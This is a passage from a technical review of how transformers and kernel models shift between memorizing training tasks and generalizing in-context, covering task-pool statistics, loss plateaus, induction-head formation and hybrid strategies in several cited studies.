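In a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero. A pool of K tasks drawn from a Gaussian has small nonzero higher cumulants by chance, and they shrink as 1/√K. For a single coefficient, the typical third cumulant is about 0.31 with 64 tasks and 0.03 with 6,400. The degree-5 component that favors the training tasks is proportional to the third cumulant, and the loss it can remove is proportional to the cumulant's square. Making the pool a hundred times larger therefore reduces the loss this component can remove about a hundredfold.

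Turnbull and Simon also prove an exact version of the link between the two solutions. For any context length, replacing the pool in the memorizing formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression, with the pool's mean and covariance in place of the true distribution's. This answers a question raised by Wurgaft and colleagues about why an imperfect learner would arrive at the solution that matches the true source of the tasks. A learner that has picked up only the pool's mean and covariance behaves as if the tasks came from a Gaussian, as they did in this experiment.

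The ideal memorizing solution approaches ridge regression far more slowly. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, point out that the number of tasks it needs to do well on new ones grows exponentially with *d*. The low cumulants of a pool can thus be almost Gaussian while the full memorizing solution still fails on new tasks. The difference between that solution and ridge regression must then lie mostly in high-degree components, which a kernel learns last.

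### Networks with a frozen first layer

Turnbull and Simon first tested the theory on kernel regression with 16 tasks of five coefficients each and contexts of seven examples. The error on the training tasks fell throughout. On new tasks, the theory predicts that the error falls as the model learns the degree-3 component, then rises as it memorizes. Theory and experiment agreed up to about 50,000 sequences, the most that Turnbull and Simon could fit. The memorizing phase comes later, so it appears only in the theoretical curve, which they extend to 10¹² sequences.

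This experiment was easier because the kernel was designed without most of the irrelevant components and the inputs in each context were adjusted to be equally spread in every direction. With such inputs, the degree-3 component is an exact multiple of ridge regression even with seven examples, so the experiment does not test how good the approximation is in short contexts.

To reach the memorizing phase, they trained random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks of finite width with a frozen first layer. The networks had 8,192 hidden units and trained on about 3.4 billion sequences from eight four-coefficient tasks, with five examples per context. They went through all three phases. At first they used the average task. After 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences, they did better on new tasks than the memorizing solution does, and their error was lowest once they had fully learned the degree-3 component.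 After about 10⁷ sequences, the error rose again as the degree-5 component appeared. In contexts this short, the degree-3 component recovers only half of the true task, so even the networks' best predictions differed noticeably from those of ridge regression.

This is strong evidence that a network can generalize first and memorize later without separate circuits, since circuits cannot form in a frozen first layer. Wurgaft and colleagues' one-layer urn network also showed transience, but it could still change its features.

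A further experiment used only four tasks. With three coefficients, four tasks have zero mean and equal spread in every direction only if they sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, such as (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on four such tasks, with 96 examples per context. The network began to generalize after about a million sequences and became nearly perfect on new tasks. It still had not memorized the four training tasks after roughly 800 million sequences.

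Four is the smallest number of tasks that could work here, because three tasks centered on zero would leave one direction without variation, and the network would learn to ignore that direction. The long context also helps, because it makes the degree-3 component almost exact and shrinks the memorizing components, whose size falls as 1/N. The tetrahedron is not Gaussian, since the product of the three coefficients is always 1 instead of averaging 0, so the theory predicts that the network would eventually memorize. This result comes from a single run.

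They also varied K from 1 to 1,024, with eight coefficients and 15 examples. The error on new tasks followed that of the memorizing solution up to K = 4, then fell until K was about 64. The networks improved with K because a larger pool of training tasks has a covariance closer to that of the true distribution. The crossover that Raventós and colleagues found in transformers looks similar but has a different cause. None of Turnbull and Simon's networks had started to memorize in the sense of favoring individual training tasks. Training stopped when the networks had learned the degree-3 component, and Turnbull and Simon estimate that the degree-5 components would have needed at least a hundred times more data.

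### Changing the pool while K stays fixed

Transformers do learn features, so Turnbull and Simon needed a separate test to see whether the theory applies to them. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks with eight coefficients, 16 examples per context, for 300,000 steps. The learning rate was constant and there was no weight decay. They gave every pool a mean of exactly zero and equal spread in every direction, and compared three types:

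- A random pool, with a fourth cumulant of total size 5.2 to 5.7.
- A symmetric pool, made of 128 tasks and their negatives, with a fourth cumulant of 2.39.
- A symmetric pool with a fourth cumulant of at most 0.002.

All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the random pool then began to memorize. Memorization started later when the fourth cumulant was reduced, and the transformers trained without a fourth cumulant were still generalizing when training ended.

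This result is a problem for any theory in which only K matters. It is also hard to explain as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Each task in a symmetric pool determines its negative, so the pool takes about half as much information to store. Memorizing it should therefore carry a smaller penalty and begin earlier, but it began later. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could still accommodate this if memorizing also had a much smaller loss advantage in the symmetric pools, but the ideal memorizing solution's error on new tasks differed only slightly between the pools. A race between solutions is easier to reconcile with the result, because some pools may take longer to memorize than others of the same size, though Nguyen and Reddy's equations do not predict which.

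The experiment does not fully isolate the fourth cumulant. Making a pool symmetric removes the third cumulant and all other odd cumulants, and the procedure used to construct the symmetric pools also reduced the sixth. A symmetric pool with its original fourth cumulant would have shown how much symmetry alone delays memorization. Comparing the two symmetric pools isolates the fourth cumulant better, because the same procedure produced both with different targets for it.

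The transformers also did not exactly follow the kernel's order of learning. In this setting the degree-3 component recovers only 64% of a task, and the degree-5 correction brings the total to 85%. A transformer that gets close to ridge regression must have learned higher-degree corrections before it started to memorize. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning acquire the useful part of degree 5 early when the pool has little skewness. If so, transformers' order of learning depends more on the pool's statistics than on polynomial degree. This is consistent with their exact result about Gaussian pools, but the kernel theory does not explain why a transformer would learn in that order.

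From these results they conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the pool is, not on how many tasks it contains. That is too strong for the standard experiments, where the experimenter draws the tasks at random and a pool becomes Gaussian only by becoming large. But the conclusion explains why K has its effect, and it predicts exceptions, such as the four-task pool, that a theory based on the number of tasks would not predict.

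### What linear attention can represent

Much of the mathematical work on in-context learning uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential function and the normalization of ordinary attention. Lu and colleagues analyze a single layer of this kind. After they drop parameters that should not help, its prediction for a new input *x*_q is

$$\hat{y} = x_q^{\top} A \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big) + x_q^{\top} b\, \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i^2\Big)$$

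Training sets the matrix *A* and the vector *b*. Both terms multiply three data values, so in Turnbull and Simon's scheme the model has only degree-3 components. In the example with two tasks, it could learn the straight line but not the bends. Turnbull and Simon conclude that linear attention cannot express the memorizing solution and therefore cannot generalize first and memorize later.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless find a transition in K. They measure how much larger the model's error is on new tasks than on training tasks. In the limit of long contexts and plentiful data, this gap is proportional to 1 − K/*d* when K is below *d*, and it is zero when K is above *d*. For example, five tasks with ten coefficients each span only five of the ten directions in which a task can vary. The model learns to ignore the other five, and on average half of a new task lies in them. Lu and colleagues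 describe the model below the transition as tending towards memorization, but it has learned the set of directions in which the training tasks vary rather than the tasks themselves.

They saw a similar transition in transformers with ordinary attention and feedforward layers, for inputs of dimension *d* = 20, 40 and 80. The gap closed at somewhat fewer than *d* tasks, and this number grew in proportion to *d*. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the threshold also doubled whenever *d* doubled, but it was about 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of roughly one.

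The amount of data may explain much of this difference. Lu and colleagues trained these transformers repeatedly on a fixed set of 10*d*² sequences, which is 4,000 for 20 dimensions and 64,000 for 80, whereas Raventós and colleagues generated new sequences at every step. If transformers, like kernels, need much more data to learn the memorizing components than the degree-3 component, then Lu and colleagues' datasets were too small for memorization to begin. This would be another case of two groups measuring different thresholds, one for learning the general method and one for keeping it.

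Lu and colleagues calculate only where training ends. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculate the path as well, for a similar linear-attention layer. From a start at zero, the weight on component *i* after training time *t* is

$$z_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)$$

The data determine both *b_i* and the rate Λ_i. As in kernel regression, the model learns some components much sooner than others.

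Bai and Huang compared training on 10 sequences with training on 100, using ten-number inputs and 100 examples per context. The training loss fell quickly in both cases. With 10 sequences, it ended near zero, but the test loss rose, so the trained model did worse on new tasks than it had with its initial all-zero weights. With 100 sequences, the test loss fell steadily. The test loss did not fall and then rise in either case. One would expect that pattern to be absent if linear attention cannot express the memorizing solution.

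With 10 training sequences, the layer fails by memorizing the sequences themselves, whereas in the standard experiment a model can memorize a pool of tasks that keep appearing in new sequences. Each of Bai and Huang's sequences has its own task and is reused at every training step. The layer has 110 adjustable weights that affect its output, enough to fit ten targets almost perfectly without finding a method that works on other sequences.

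### One solution or two circuits

The theory describes what a network computes, but different mechanisms can produce the same computation. Any predictor can be split into low- and high-degree components, even one that adds the outputs of two separate circuits. If a generalizing circuit formed first and a memorizing circuit later took over, the high-degree components would also appear late. Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment measures errors on new and old tasks, so it shows which property of the pool drives memorization but not whether a new circuit carries it out. Gibson and colleagues did find different circuits for the two solutions in Markov-chain transformers.

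Kernel regression also lacks some of the behavior that the race explains well. It has a single solution for a given set of training data, so it cannot end in one of two states depending on the random seed, as Kirsch and colleagues' networks did near their threshold, and it has no attention pattern to slow down, which is how Gibson and colleagues moved the first threshold. However, these results come from images and Markov chains, and Turnbull and Simon claim to have worked out the theory only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They expect the generalizing solution to be a simple part of the memorizing one in other settings too, but they have not shown it.

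Even within regression, the neat division at the second cumulant depends on the tasks being Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues also tried a Laplace distribution, which has a nonzero fourth cumulant, and their networks above the threshold still learned the best estimator for it. The fourth cumulant of a large pool of Laplace tasks mostly reflects the distribution that new tasks come from, so a network has to learn it to generalize well. The theory would need a more general form, in which a network starts memorizing when it learns statistics that the pool does not share with its source. But a single cumulant of a finite pool contains both shared and accidental information, so a network would have no simple reason to learn all the shared statistics first.

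The theory also doesn't predict a number of tasks above which memorization never happens. The memorizing components shrink as the number of tasks K grows but never disappear, so a kernel model with enough data will memorize any finite pool of tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite trend above 2¹⁵ tasks, where more data brought their transformers closer to ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon trained their own transformers on 256 tasks, far fewer than 2¹⁵.

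## Whether diversity slows memorization or speeds up generalization

More diverse training data could favor the generalizing solution either by slowing memorization or by speeding up generalization. Networks usually learn the generalizing solution at the end of a loss plateau, so learning it sooner means shortening the plateau. Finding out whether diversity does this requires knowing what keeps a network on the plateau.

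### Parts that are useless alone

In an induction head, the first attention layer copies preceding tokens, the second finds a match, and a final step turns the match into a prediction. Each of these parts lowers the loss only if the others already partly work, so none of them receives much gradient at the start of training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which the product of three vectors has to match a target. With one number per part, the loss and the speed at which *a* changes are

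$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and *b* and *c* follow the same rule. If all three numbers start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01. The loss takes 7.4 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.45, then only 2.1 more to fall from 0.45 to 0.05. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 from the start, the loss reaches 0.05 after about one unit, without a plateau. If all three start at exactly zero, nothing moves at all. That point is a saddle, where the slope is zero although the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

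Singh and colleagues tested whether real transformers behave this way by training a two-layer attention-only network on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters and then an unlabeled one from one of the same two classes. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not store a fixed label for each character. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, because the network gave equal weight to the two labels in the context, and then jumped to 99.99%.

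They then repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, replacing each clamped part's output with the ideal output throughout training. When they clamped the matching operation, the network learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau. When they clamped the first layer instead, a sudden drop remained, but it took about 75,000 steps rather than 200,000. The matching part learned almost smoothly only when they clamped both the first layer and the copying. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts slow each other's learning: attending to the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the copying as easy.

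Clamping is more informative than measuring the parts during an ordinary run. Those measurements do show that the network learns to copy the label before it learns the rest. But both seem to emerge suddenly, which hides the fact that copying has no plateau of its own.

### What pushes a network off the plateau

If a plateau were perfectly flat, a network would leave it only by chance, possibly in the wrong direction. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, found that learning an easier and less useful skill can move the network off the plateau.

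His networks classified an item after seeing eight labeled items, with 32 possible labels. They soon learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Much later they abruptly learned to pick the right one. Reddy reduced the process to three numbers, one for each attention layer and one for the classifier that reads their output. At the starting point, only the classifier's number has any slope:

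$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c} = -\frac{L - N}{L\,(2N + 1)}$$

Here *c* is the strength of the classifier, *L* is the number of labels and *N* is the number of items in the context. With 32 labels and eight items, the slope is −0.044. The classifier therefore improves slowly by learning to predict labels that appear in the context. As *c* grows, the two attention layers begin to receive a gradient, and the loss drops steeply.

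This account can be tested by removing the slope. If there are only eight labels and each appears once in every context, guessing among them gains nothing, so the slope is zero. In six runs of a reduced network under these conditions, two learned to copy the right label and four ended at a poorer solution. The full transformer also became unreliable. Similarly, far fewer transformers learned to copy in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment with balanced labels, which removed a different push.

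### Deriving the escape time

Gibson and colleagues calculate the push for Markov chains, in the limit of infinitely many chains. On the plateau, their networks predict from the frequencies of single states. They ask how long the networks take to form an induction head and predict from transitions between states instead.

No state is special when averaged over all chains, so Gibson and colleagues could simplify an attention-only transformer to eight parameters, not counting those that set its preferences for particular positions. The reduced network's prediction is a weighted mixture of four paths: the current state itself, the output of the first attention layer, the output of the second, and the output of the two in succession. Training quickly drives the weight of the first path to zero because repeating the current state is a poor prediction on average. The other three paths then have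 a weight of about ⅓ each.

Only two other numbers matter for leaving the plateau: δ, how strongly the first layer favors the previous position, and β, how strongly the second layer favors positions where the first layer's output resembles the current state. When both are zero, each layer averages over the whole context.

A rough calculation, which replaces sums over the sequence with their expected values, finds that the loss depends at first only on the product βδ. The starting point would then be a saddle, and the network could equally well move towards negative values of both numbers, away from the induction head. A more careful calculation finds two small linear terms:

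$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - c_\delta\,\delta - c_\beta\,\beta, \qquad c_\delta \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad c_\beta \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}$$

ℒ₀ is the loss on the plateau, and *H_N* is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of N. *F* and *I* are positive numbers that depend only on the distribution of chains.

*F* measures how often a chain returns to the state it was in two steps earlier. With ten states, this would happen 10% of the time if the two states were independent. Averaged over states and random chains, it happens 10.8% of the time, because some states are likely to repeat, often twice in a row. This makes *F* equal to 0.082. The state just before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a state from a random position. The path that outputs the first layer's result directly benefits a little from this, so δ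 rises. It is a coincidence that this path pushes δ in the right direction, since the finished induction head doesn't use it.

The push on β has a different cause. Suppose state 7 often follows state 3. A 7 then often has a 3 just before it, so the first layer's average at that position contains slightly more 3s than usual. If the current state is 3 and the second layer attends more to positions whose averages contain more 3s, it will retrieve more 7s than chance. The preceding state is only one of about *i* states in the average at position *i*, so that position contributes about 1/*i*, and summing over positions gives *H_N*. Gibson and colleagues prove that this effect is positive for every chain, not just on average.

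Under these two pushes, β and δ grow at constant rates until they are large enough for the attention to become selective, and then the loss falls steeply. The faster of the two, β, sets the waiting time:

$$\tau \propto \frac{N}{H_N} \sim \frac{N}{\log N}$$

Going from 256 to 1,024 states per sequence should therefore make the plateau about 3.3 times longer. If the network predicts the next state at every position instead of only at the end, short contexts also contribute to the gradient. The length of the plateau is then proportional to 2N/(log N)², so the same increase in states makes it about 2.6 times longer.

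Gibson and colleagues tested the derivation by removing one of the pushes. They randomly resampled the second-to-last state of each generated sequence, which destroyed the tendency to return but left the long-range statistics unchanged. The parameter β still grew in proportion to time, as predicted. Without its own push, δ could grow only through its coupling to β, and it grew with the square of time. They also confirmed the N/log N law in the reduced network and in a two-layer transformer without its first feedforward layer.

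The formula is less reliable for predicting how ordinary transformers behave. It holds for plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding relative position, whereas Gibson and colleagues measured their thresholds in networks with a more elaborate optimizer and position encoding. They say that such additions have effects the theory does not capture. The wait probably still has the same cause, which is that parts of the network that depend on each other receive a weak training signal.

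The formula does not include the number of chains, K, because its derivation assumes an unlimited supply. But *F* and *I* are averages over chains, and an average over a hundred chains is usually close to the average over all of them. A network trained on a moderately large pool should therefore leave the plateau at about the same time as one trained on an unlimited supply, unless it memorizes first.

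### Mixing kinds of task

Task variety can greatly shorten the plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer transformers on up to six function classes at once. Surprisingly, these networks learned all their classes much sooner than networks trained on a single class.

In their main experiment, every input *x* is a list of ten numbers, and a sequence contains 120 examples of a single function. Four of the classes are kinds of regression:

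- Linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the ten numbers.
- Sparse linear regression, where only three of the weights are nonzero.
- Quadratic regression, where the output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs.
- LeakyReLU regression, which is linear regression with negative outputs halved.

The other two classes use inputs whose entries are +1 or −1. The output is the product of the entries at two positions in Sparse Parity(2) and at three in Sparse Parity(3). These positions stay fixed within a sequence, and the network has to infer them from the examples.

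Every training step used 64 sequences regardless of the number of classes, so a class in a mixture of six supplied a sixth as many sequences per step as it did alone. Kim and colleagues rescaled the loss of each class so that its plateau had a height of about 1, and counted a network as having escaped when its average loss over 100 steps fell below 0.8. They trained on every combination of the six classes, three times each. The table gives the average number of steps before each class escaped its plateau. The last column gives the number of sequences a class needed when trained alone, divided by the number of its own sequences it needed in the mixture of six.

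| Function class | Alone | With one other | With two others | With five others | Reduction in own sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 4,800 | 1,900 | 112 times |
| Sparse linear regression | 33,800 | 17,500 | 5,300 | 1,900 | 107 times |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 5,100 | 2,400 | 43 times |
| LeakyReLU regression | 9,700 | 3,700 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 31 times |
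| Sparse Parity(2) | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 6,600 | 2,300 | over 2,600 times |
| Sparse Parity(3) | over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 9,600 | 3,200 | over 1,800 times |

When the network trained on linear regression alone, it saw about 2.28 million sequences before it escaped (35,600 steps of 64 sequences each). When it trained on the mixture of six classes, it saw about 20,300 linear regression sequences before escaping (1,900 steps with an average of 10.7 each), 112 times fewer. Even counting all six classes, it saw only about 122,000 sequences, 19 times fewer than with linear regression alone.

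The exact ratios are uncertain because single-class runs vary a lot. For a later experiment, Kim and colleagues saved a network trained on sparse linear regression as it left the plateau, which took only 7,000 steps, compared with the average of 33,800 in the table. But this variation is unlikely to explain an effect that appears in all six classes and grows with almost every class added.

Training on the full mixture must make even the easiest class easier to learn. LeakyReLU regression, the quickest class when trained alone, took 9,700 steps to escape the loss plateau, while in the full mixture the slowest class escaped after 3,200. The speedup therefore cannot come only from the network learning the easiest class first and applying what it has learned to the rest.

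Kim and colleagues found shorter plateaus in hundreds of combinations. The effect also appeared when one class supplied half the data and four others an eighth each, and in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that process sequences without ordinary attention. In a small language task, the network saw lists of four words and had to infer from five examples which word to select from a sixth list. Trained on this task alone, it stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. When they added the same task with lists of two words, it left the plateau after 3,200 steps.

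### What the function classes share

A network on one of these plateaus has already learned something. Kim and colleagues found that its predictions were almost identical to the best predictions that ignore which particular function produced the examples. In linear regression, for instance, such a predictor uses the average weights of the whole class. When trained on a mixture of classes, the network used the examples to recognize the class and then applied that class's average function, but it did not yet use them to estimate the function itself.

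Sparse Parity(2) shows this, because accuracy on the plateau was about 55% instead of the 50% expected from random guessing. If an input contains nine +1s and a single −1, the product is +1 for 36 of the 45 possible pairs of positions, so always answering +1 to that input is right 80% of the time. Most inputs are more evenly mixed, so the advantage is smaller. Giving the best fixed answer for each input is right about 55% of the time overall.

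To explain the speed-up, Kim and colleagues propose that the network must learn some structure shared by all the classes before it can use the examples. On their hypothesis, the plateau is the time it takes to learn this structure, and training on several classes makes the structure easier to learn because each class gives the network a different view of it.

One experiment tested whether different classes of tasks share a structure by training a network on one class until it left the plateau and then switching it to another. It left the second plateau sooner than a network starting from random weights, so the first class had taught it something that the second also needed. This supports the idea of a shared structure, but it does not explain why learning several classes together should be faster than learning the easiest one alone.

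Kim and colleagues ran a toy experiment without sequences or attention. They trained a two-layer network to learn 15 functions of 150 inputs, each a different weighted sum of the same ten hidden features. In one version they drew all 15 sets of weights around a single mean, and in the other they drew each set around its own mean. The plateau was much shorter in the second version, although the number of functions and features was the same. Other network sizes gave similar results. The experiment reproduces the effect in a simple setting, which makes the hypothesis more plausible, but Kim and colleagues do not derive the speed-up from the equations of training.

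The theories of the plateau suggest one way diversity could speed up generalization. If several parts of the model slow each other's learning, a function class that gives even one of them a stronger training signal will help the others learn too, and so will help every class that needs them. Different classes might strengthen the signal to different parts. This remains a guess, since Kim and colleagues did not measure how strong a signal each class gives each part.

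Kim and colleagues tested whether the shared structure is an induction head, and it doesn't seem to be. They trained networks on a retrieval task, in which the network has to find an earlier copy of a key and report the value that followed it, which is exactly what an induction head does. Networks that had learned this task had no significant advantage when they moved on to regression or parity. The result also makes a more trivial explanation of the transfer experiment less likely, that leaving one plateau makes it easier for any network to leave another. But it limits how far the derivation by Gibson and colleagues can be applied, because the parts that depend on each other in regression may not be the parts of an induction head. Kim and colleagues say they cannot yet specify what the shared structure is.

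Mixing tasks also doesn't always help every class in the mixture. In Regbench, a task from earlier work, a network predicts sequences generated by random automata, which are simple machines that move between states and emit symbols. Training on Regbench together with quadratic regression shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their finding as a general tendency rather than a law.

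### What this means for the threshold

The experiments by Kim and colleagues cannot establish that transformers generalize above a certain number of tasks because diversity makes the general method easier to learn. The experiments vary the number of kinds of task, but they leave out the competition between memorizing and generalizing that produces the threshold. Kim and colleagues drew a function afresh for every sequence. In the regression classes no function ever came back, so there was no pool to memorize. The parity classes are finite, with 45 and 120 possible functions, but training covered all of them, so memorizing every function in a class was the same as having a general method for it. A network in these experiments could be slow or fast to learn to use its examples, but it could not learn a solution that works on the training tasks and fails on new ones.

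Varying the task count K instead mainly affects memorization. Gibson and colleagues found that above their first threshold, adding chains slows memorization but barely changes how many training steps the induction head takes to form. Consistent with this, slowing the induction head or speeding up memorization raised the number of chains needed to reach the threshold. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, which treats the memorizing and generalizing circuits as largely independent, memorization time grows as K^0.7, while the time to learn to copy does not depend directly on K. Turnbull and Simon's kernel theory does not involve circuits, but the number of sequences it requires for the generalizing component depends on the context length and the number of coefficients, not on the number of tasks.

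A larger pool can still bring generalization forward indirectly, because slower memorization leaves more error for the generalizing circuit to learn from. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, this effect is large only just above the threshold. A network there can learn to copy sooner with a larger pool because memorization interferes less, even though copying itself is no easier to learn.

Diversity slows memorization and also makes it less effective at reducing loss. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of an ideal predictor that identifies the chain from single-state frequencies, the form of memorization that competes with the induction head at the first threshold. With more chains in the pool, more of them have similar frequencies, and a sequence of 256 states is often too short to tell them apart. The predictor's loss therefore rises with K and eventually exceeds that of the ideal generalizing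 predictor. The better form of memorization, which uses transitions, is not affected in the same way. With 128 chains, it comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, compared with about 1,000 for the form that uses single-state frequencies.

There is even evidence that more diversity can slow generalization. Singh and colleagues found that their networks took longer to form induction heads when they increased the number of character classes or the number of labels. By clamping the other parts of the network, they showed that more classes made only matching harder to learn, while more labels made only copying harder. These networks could not answer by remembering a label for each character, so competition with that kind of memorization cannot explain the delay.

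The Markov-chain result probably doesn't conflict with this one. Adding characters requires the matching operation to become more precise because it has more items to tell apart, whereas adding Markov chains leaves the network matching the same ten states. The time to generalize should stay constant only if new tasks leave the general method as hard to learn as before. In regression, a very small pool of tasks can also prevent the network from learning the general method properly, as in the linear-attention model of Lu and colleagues. But this effect disappears once the pool covers about equally all the directions in which tasks can vary, which happens far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found.

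Other changes to the data do seem to speed up generalization. Reddy found that networks relied more on the context both when he added classes and when he put more examples of the target's class into each context. He suggests that additional classes slow down recall, whereas additional examples speed up learning from the context. Because both changes favor generalization, we can't tell from a network's final behavior whether a change slowed recall or sped up learning from the context.

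Task variety could influence the threshold in the same way, although Kim and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a network trains on a fixed pool of regression vectors and also on other function classes. If the added classes shorten the plateau without speeding up memorization, and the two solutions are in a race, the network should begin to generalize at a smaller K. But the added classes may well speed up memorization too, because the two solutions can share parts. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, the induction head and the circuit that memorizes from transitions both need the first layer to attend to the previous state. If other function classes helped a network learn such a shared part, they would speed up both solutions, and the threshold could move in either direction.

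## Whether the two solutions use separate parts of the network

In the race Nguyen and Reddy describe, the scores of two separate circuits add up, and each circuit can slow the other only by leaving it less error to learn from. Circuits that share a part can affect each other directly. Learning one also trains part of the other if both need the shared part to do the same thing, but it can block the other if they need that part to do different things.

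If the two circuits are separate, making memorization impossible should lead the network to generalize sooner, because nothing else reduces the error. The network may take longer to generalize if the circuits share parts.

### Evidence for separate circuits

Nguyen and Reddy checked their assumption in one-layer transformers that learned to copy and later lost the ability. They compared the loss on new items with the loss on training items that have no copy in the context. Suppose the attention head contributes a score of size *w* and the network has memorized little. When the head copies the right label, the loss is about e^(−*w*). When there is no copy, the head still retrieves some label with similar strength. That label is wrong about half the time, at a cost of about *w*, so the average loss is about *w*/2. This gives

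$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}$$

When the loss on new items is 0.01, the loss on training items without a copy should therefore be 2.3. Once the network has memorized most items, the same formula should hold with the two losses swapped. The measured losses followed this relation closely, which is good evidence that this network adds the two scores together.

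*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. The network reads pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and must predict that token's partner. Common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can memorize, while rare tokens never recur. Under simplifying assumptions, Musat and colleagues prove that if the attention and output weights start in a certain 28-dimensional space, training keeps them there. In practice, nearly all the learning happened along four directions. Three of them form an induction head, and the fourth links a token directly to its usual partner. The first three alone produced in-context learning, and the fourth alone produced in-weights learning.

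These two circuits also interact only through the loss. After the network has memorized the usual partners, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of

$$r + (1 - r)\,v$$

where *r* is the share of rare tokens and *v* is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head learns at about a fifth of its original speed.

In both studies, however, the target alone determines the memorized answer, so memorization can bypass attention. There is less reason to expect separate circuits when memorization also uses the context.

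### A hybrid strategy

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a network that memorizes through attention. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for rivals who also cooperate. The network was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters with 20 images each. Each sequence shows two labeled images and then an unlabeled query image from the same class as one of them. Every class keeps its own label throughout training, unlike in the group's earlier clamping experiments on induction heads, where the labels changed from sequence to sequence. The network can therefore either copy the label from the context or memorize it.

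Four tests distinguish the strategies:

| Test | Change to the sequence | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Two arbitrary labels replace the usual ones | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | The query's class and its label are both absent | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
| Hybrid | The correct label is present, but next to an image of another class | Recognizing the remembered label among those in the context |
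| Swapped labels | The two images exchange labels | Copying scores 1, and following remembered labels scores 0 |

The network first learned to copy labels from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could do both the in-context and the hybrid test, and the swapped-label score fell towards 0. After that, in-context learning disappeared. The network could still almost always pick the right label when it was one of the two in the context, but it could hardly ever produce the label when it wasn't. Even after a run 16 times as long, its accuracy on the in-weights test was only 0.08%, so it had not switched to ordinary recall. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

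### What the strategies share

To find which layer drives the switch from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different points in training. They first replaced the second layer and output weights in every saved version of the network with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial plateau, these combinations behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. When they instead kept the first layer from one point in training and took the second from later points, the behavior stopped changing. So the first layer drives the switch, and the second layer hardly changes during it.

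The attention patterns suggest how this works. Early in training, the first layer attends from each label to the image just before it. The second layer can then compare these images with the query and copy the label of the one that matches. Later in training, the first layer attends to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turns each label into a typical image of its class, which the second layer compares with the query. They could not verify this directly, but the hybrid strategy does depend on the first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer matches against lowered accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%.

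This dependence is surprising because a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy just as well. The two-layer network seems to use a more complicated version than it needs, one that relies on the same second layer as in-context learning.

### Help from the strategy that wins

Singh and colleagues next made memorization impossible by assigning labels at random in every sequence. The network stayed on a long plateau, although it had learned to copy quickly with fixed labels. If the circuits were separate, removing memorization should have helped in-context learning. The network learned to copy quickly again when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run and kept those weights frozen.

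The ordinary run had passed through a phase of in-context learning, which could have shaped those weights. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy can solve. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only when taken from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. The layer had not learned enough before then and was probably too specialized afterward. This result is the best evidence that learning to memorize can help a network learn to generalize.

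The same run showed how memorizing can also block generalization. Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in the run and continued training them on ordinary sequences, where both strategies work. Networks from early in the run temporarily learned to copy, but those that had fully learned the hybrid strategy never did. Speed therefore still matters, as in Nguyen and Reddy's race. In-context learning appears only if learning the hybrid strategy has begun to train the second layer but the strategy has not yet taken over the first.

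The hybrid strategy helps in-context learning develop but does not depend on it. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed at nearly its usual pace.

### Cooperation and competition in one equation

Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model by extending the product of three parts from their earlier work. With one number per part and a target of 1 for each, its loss is

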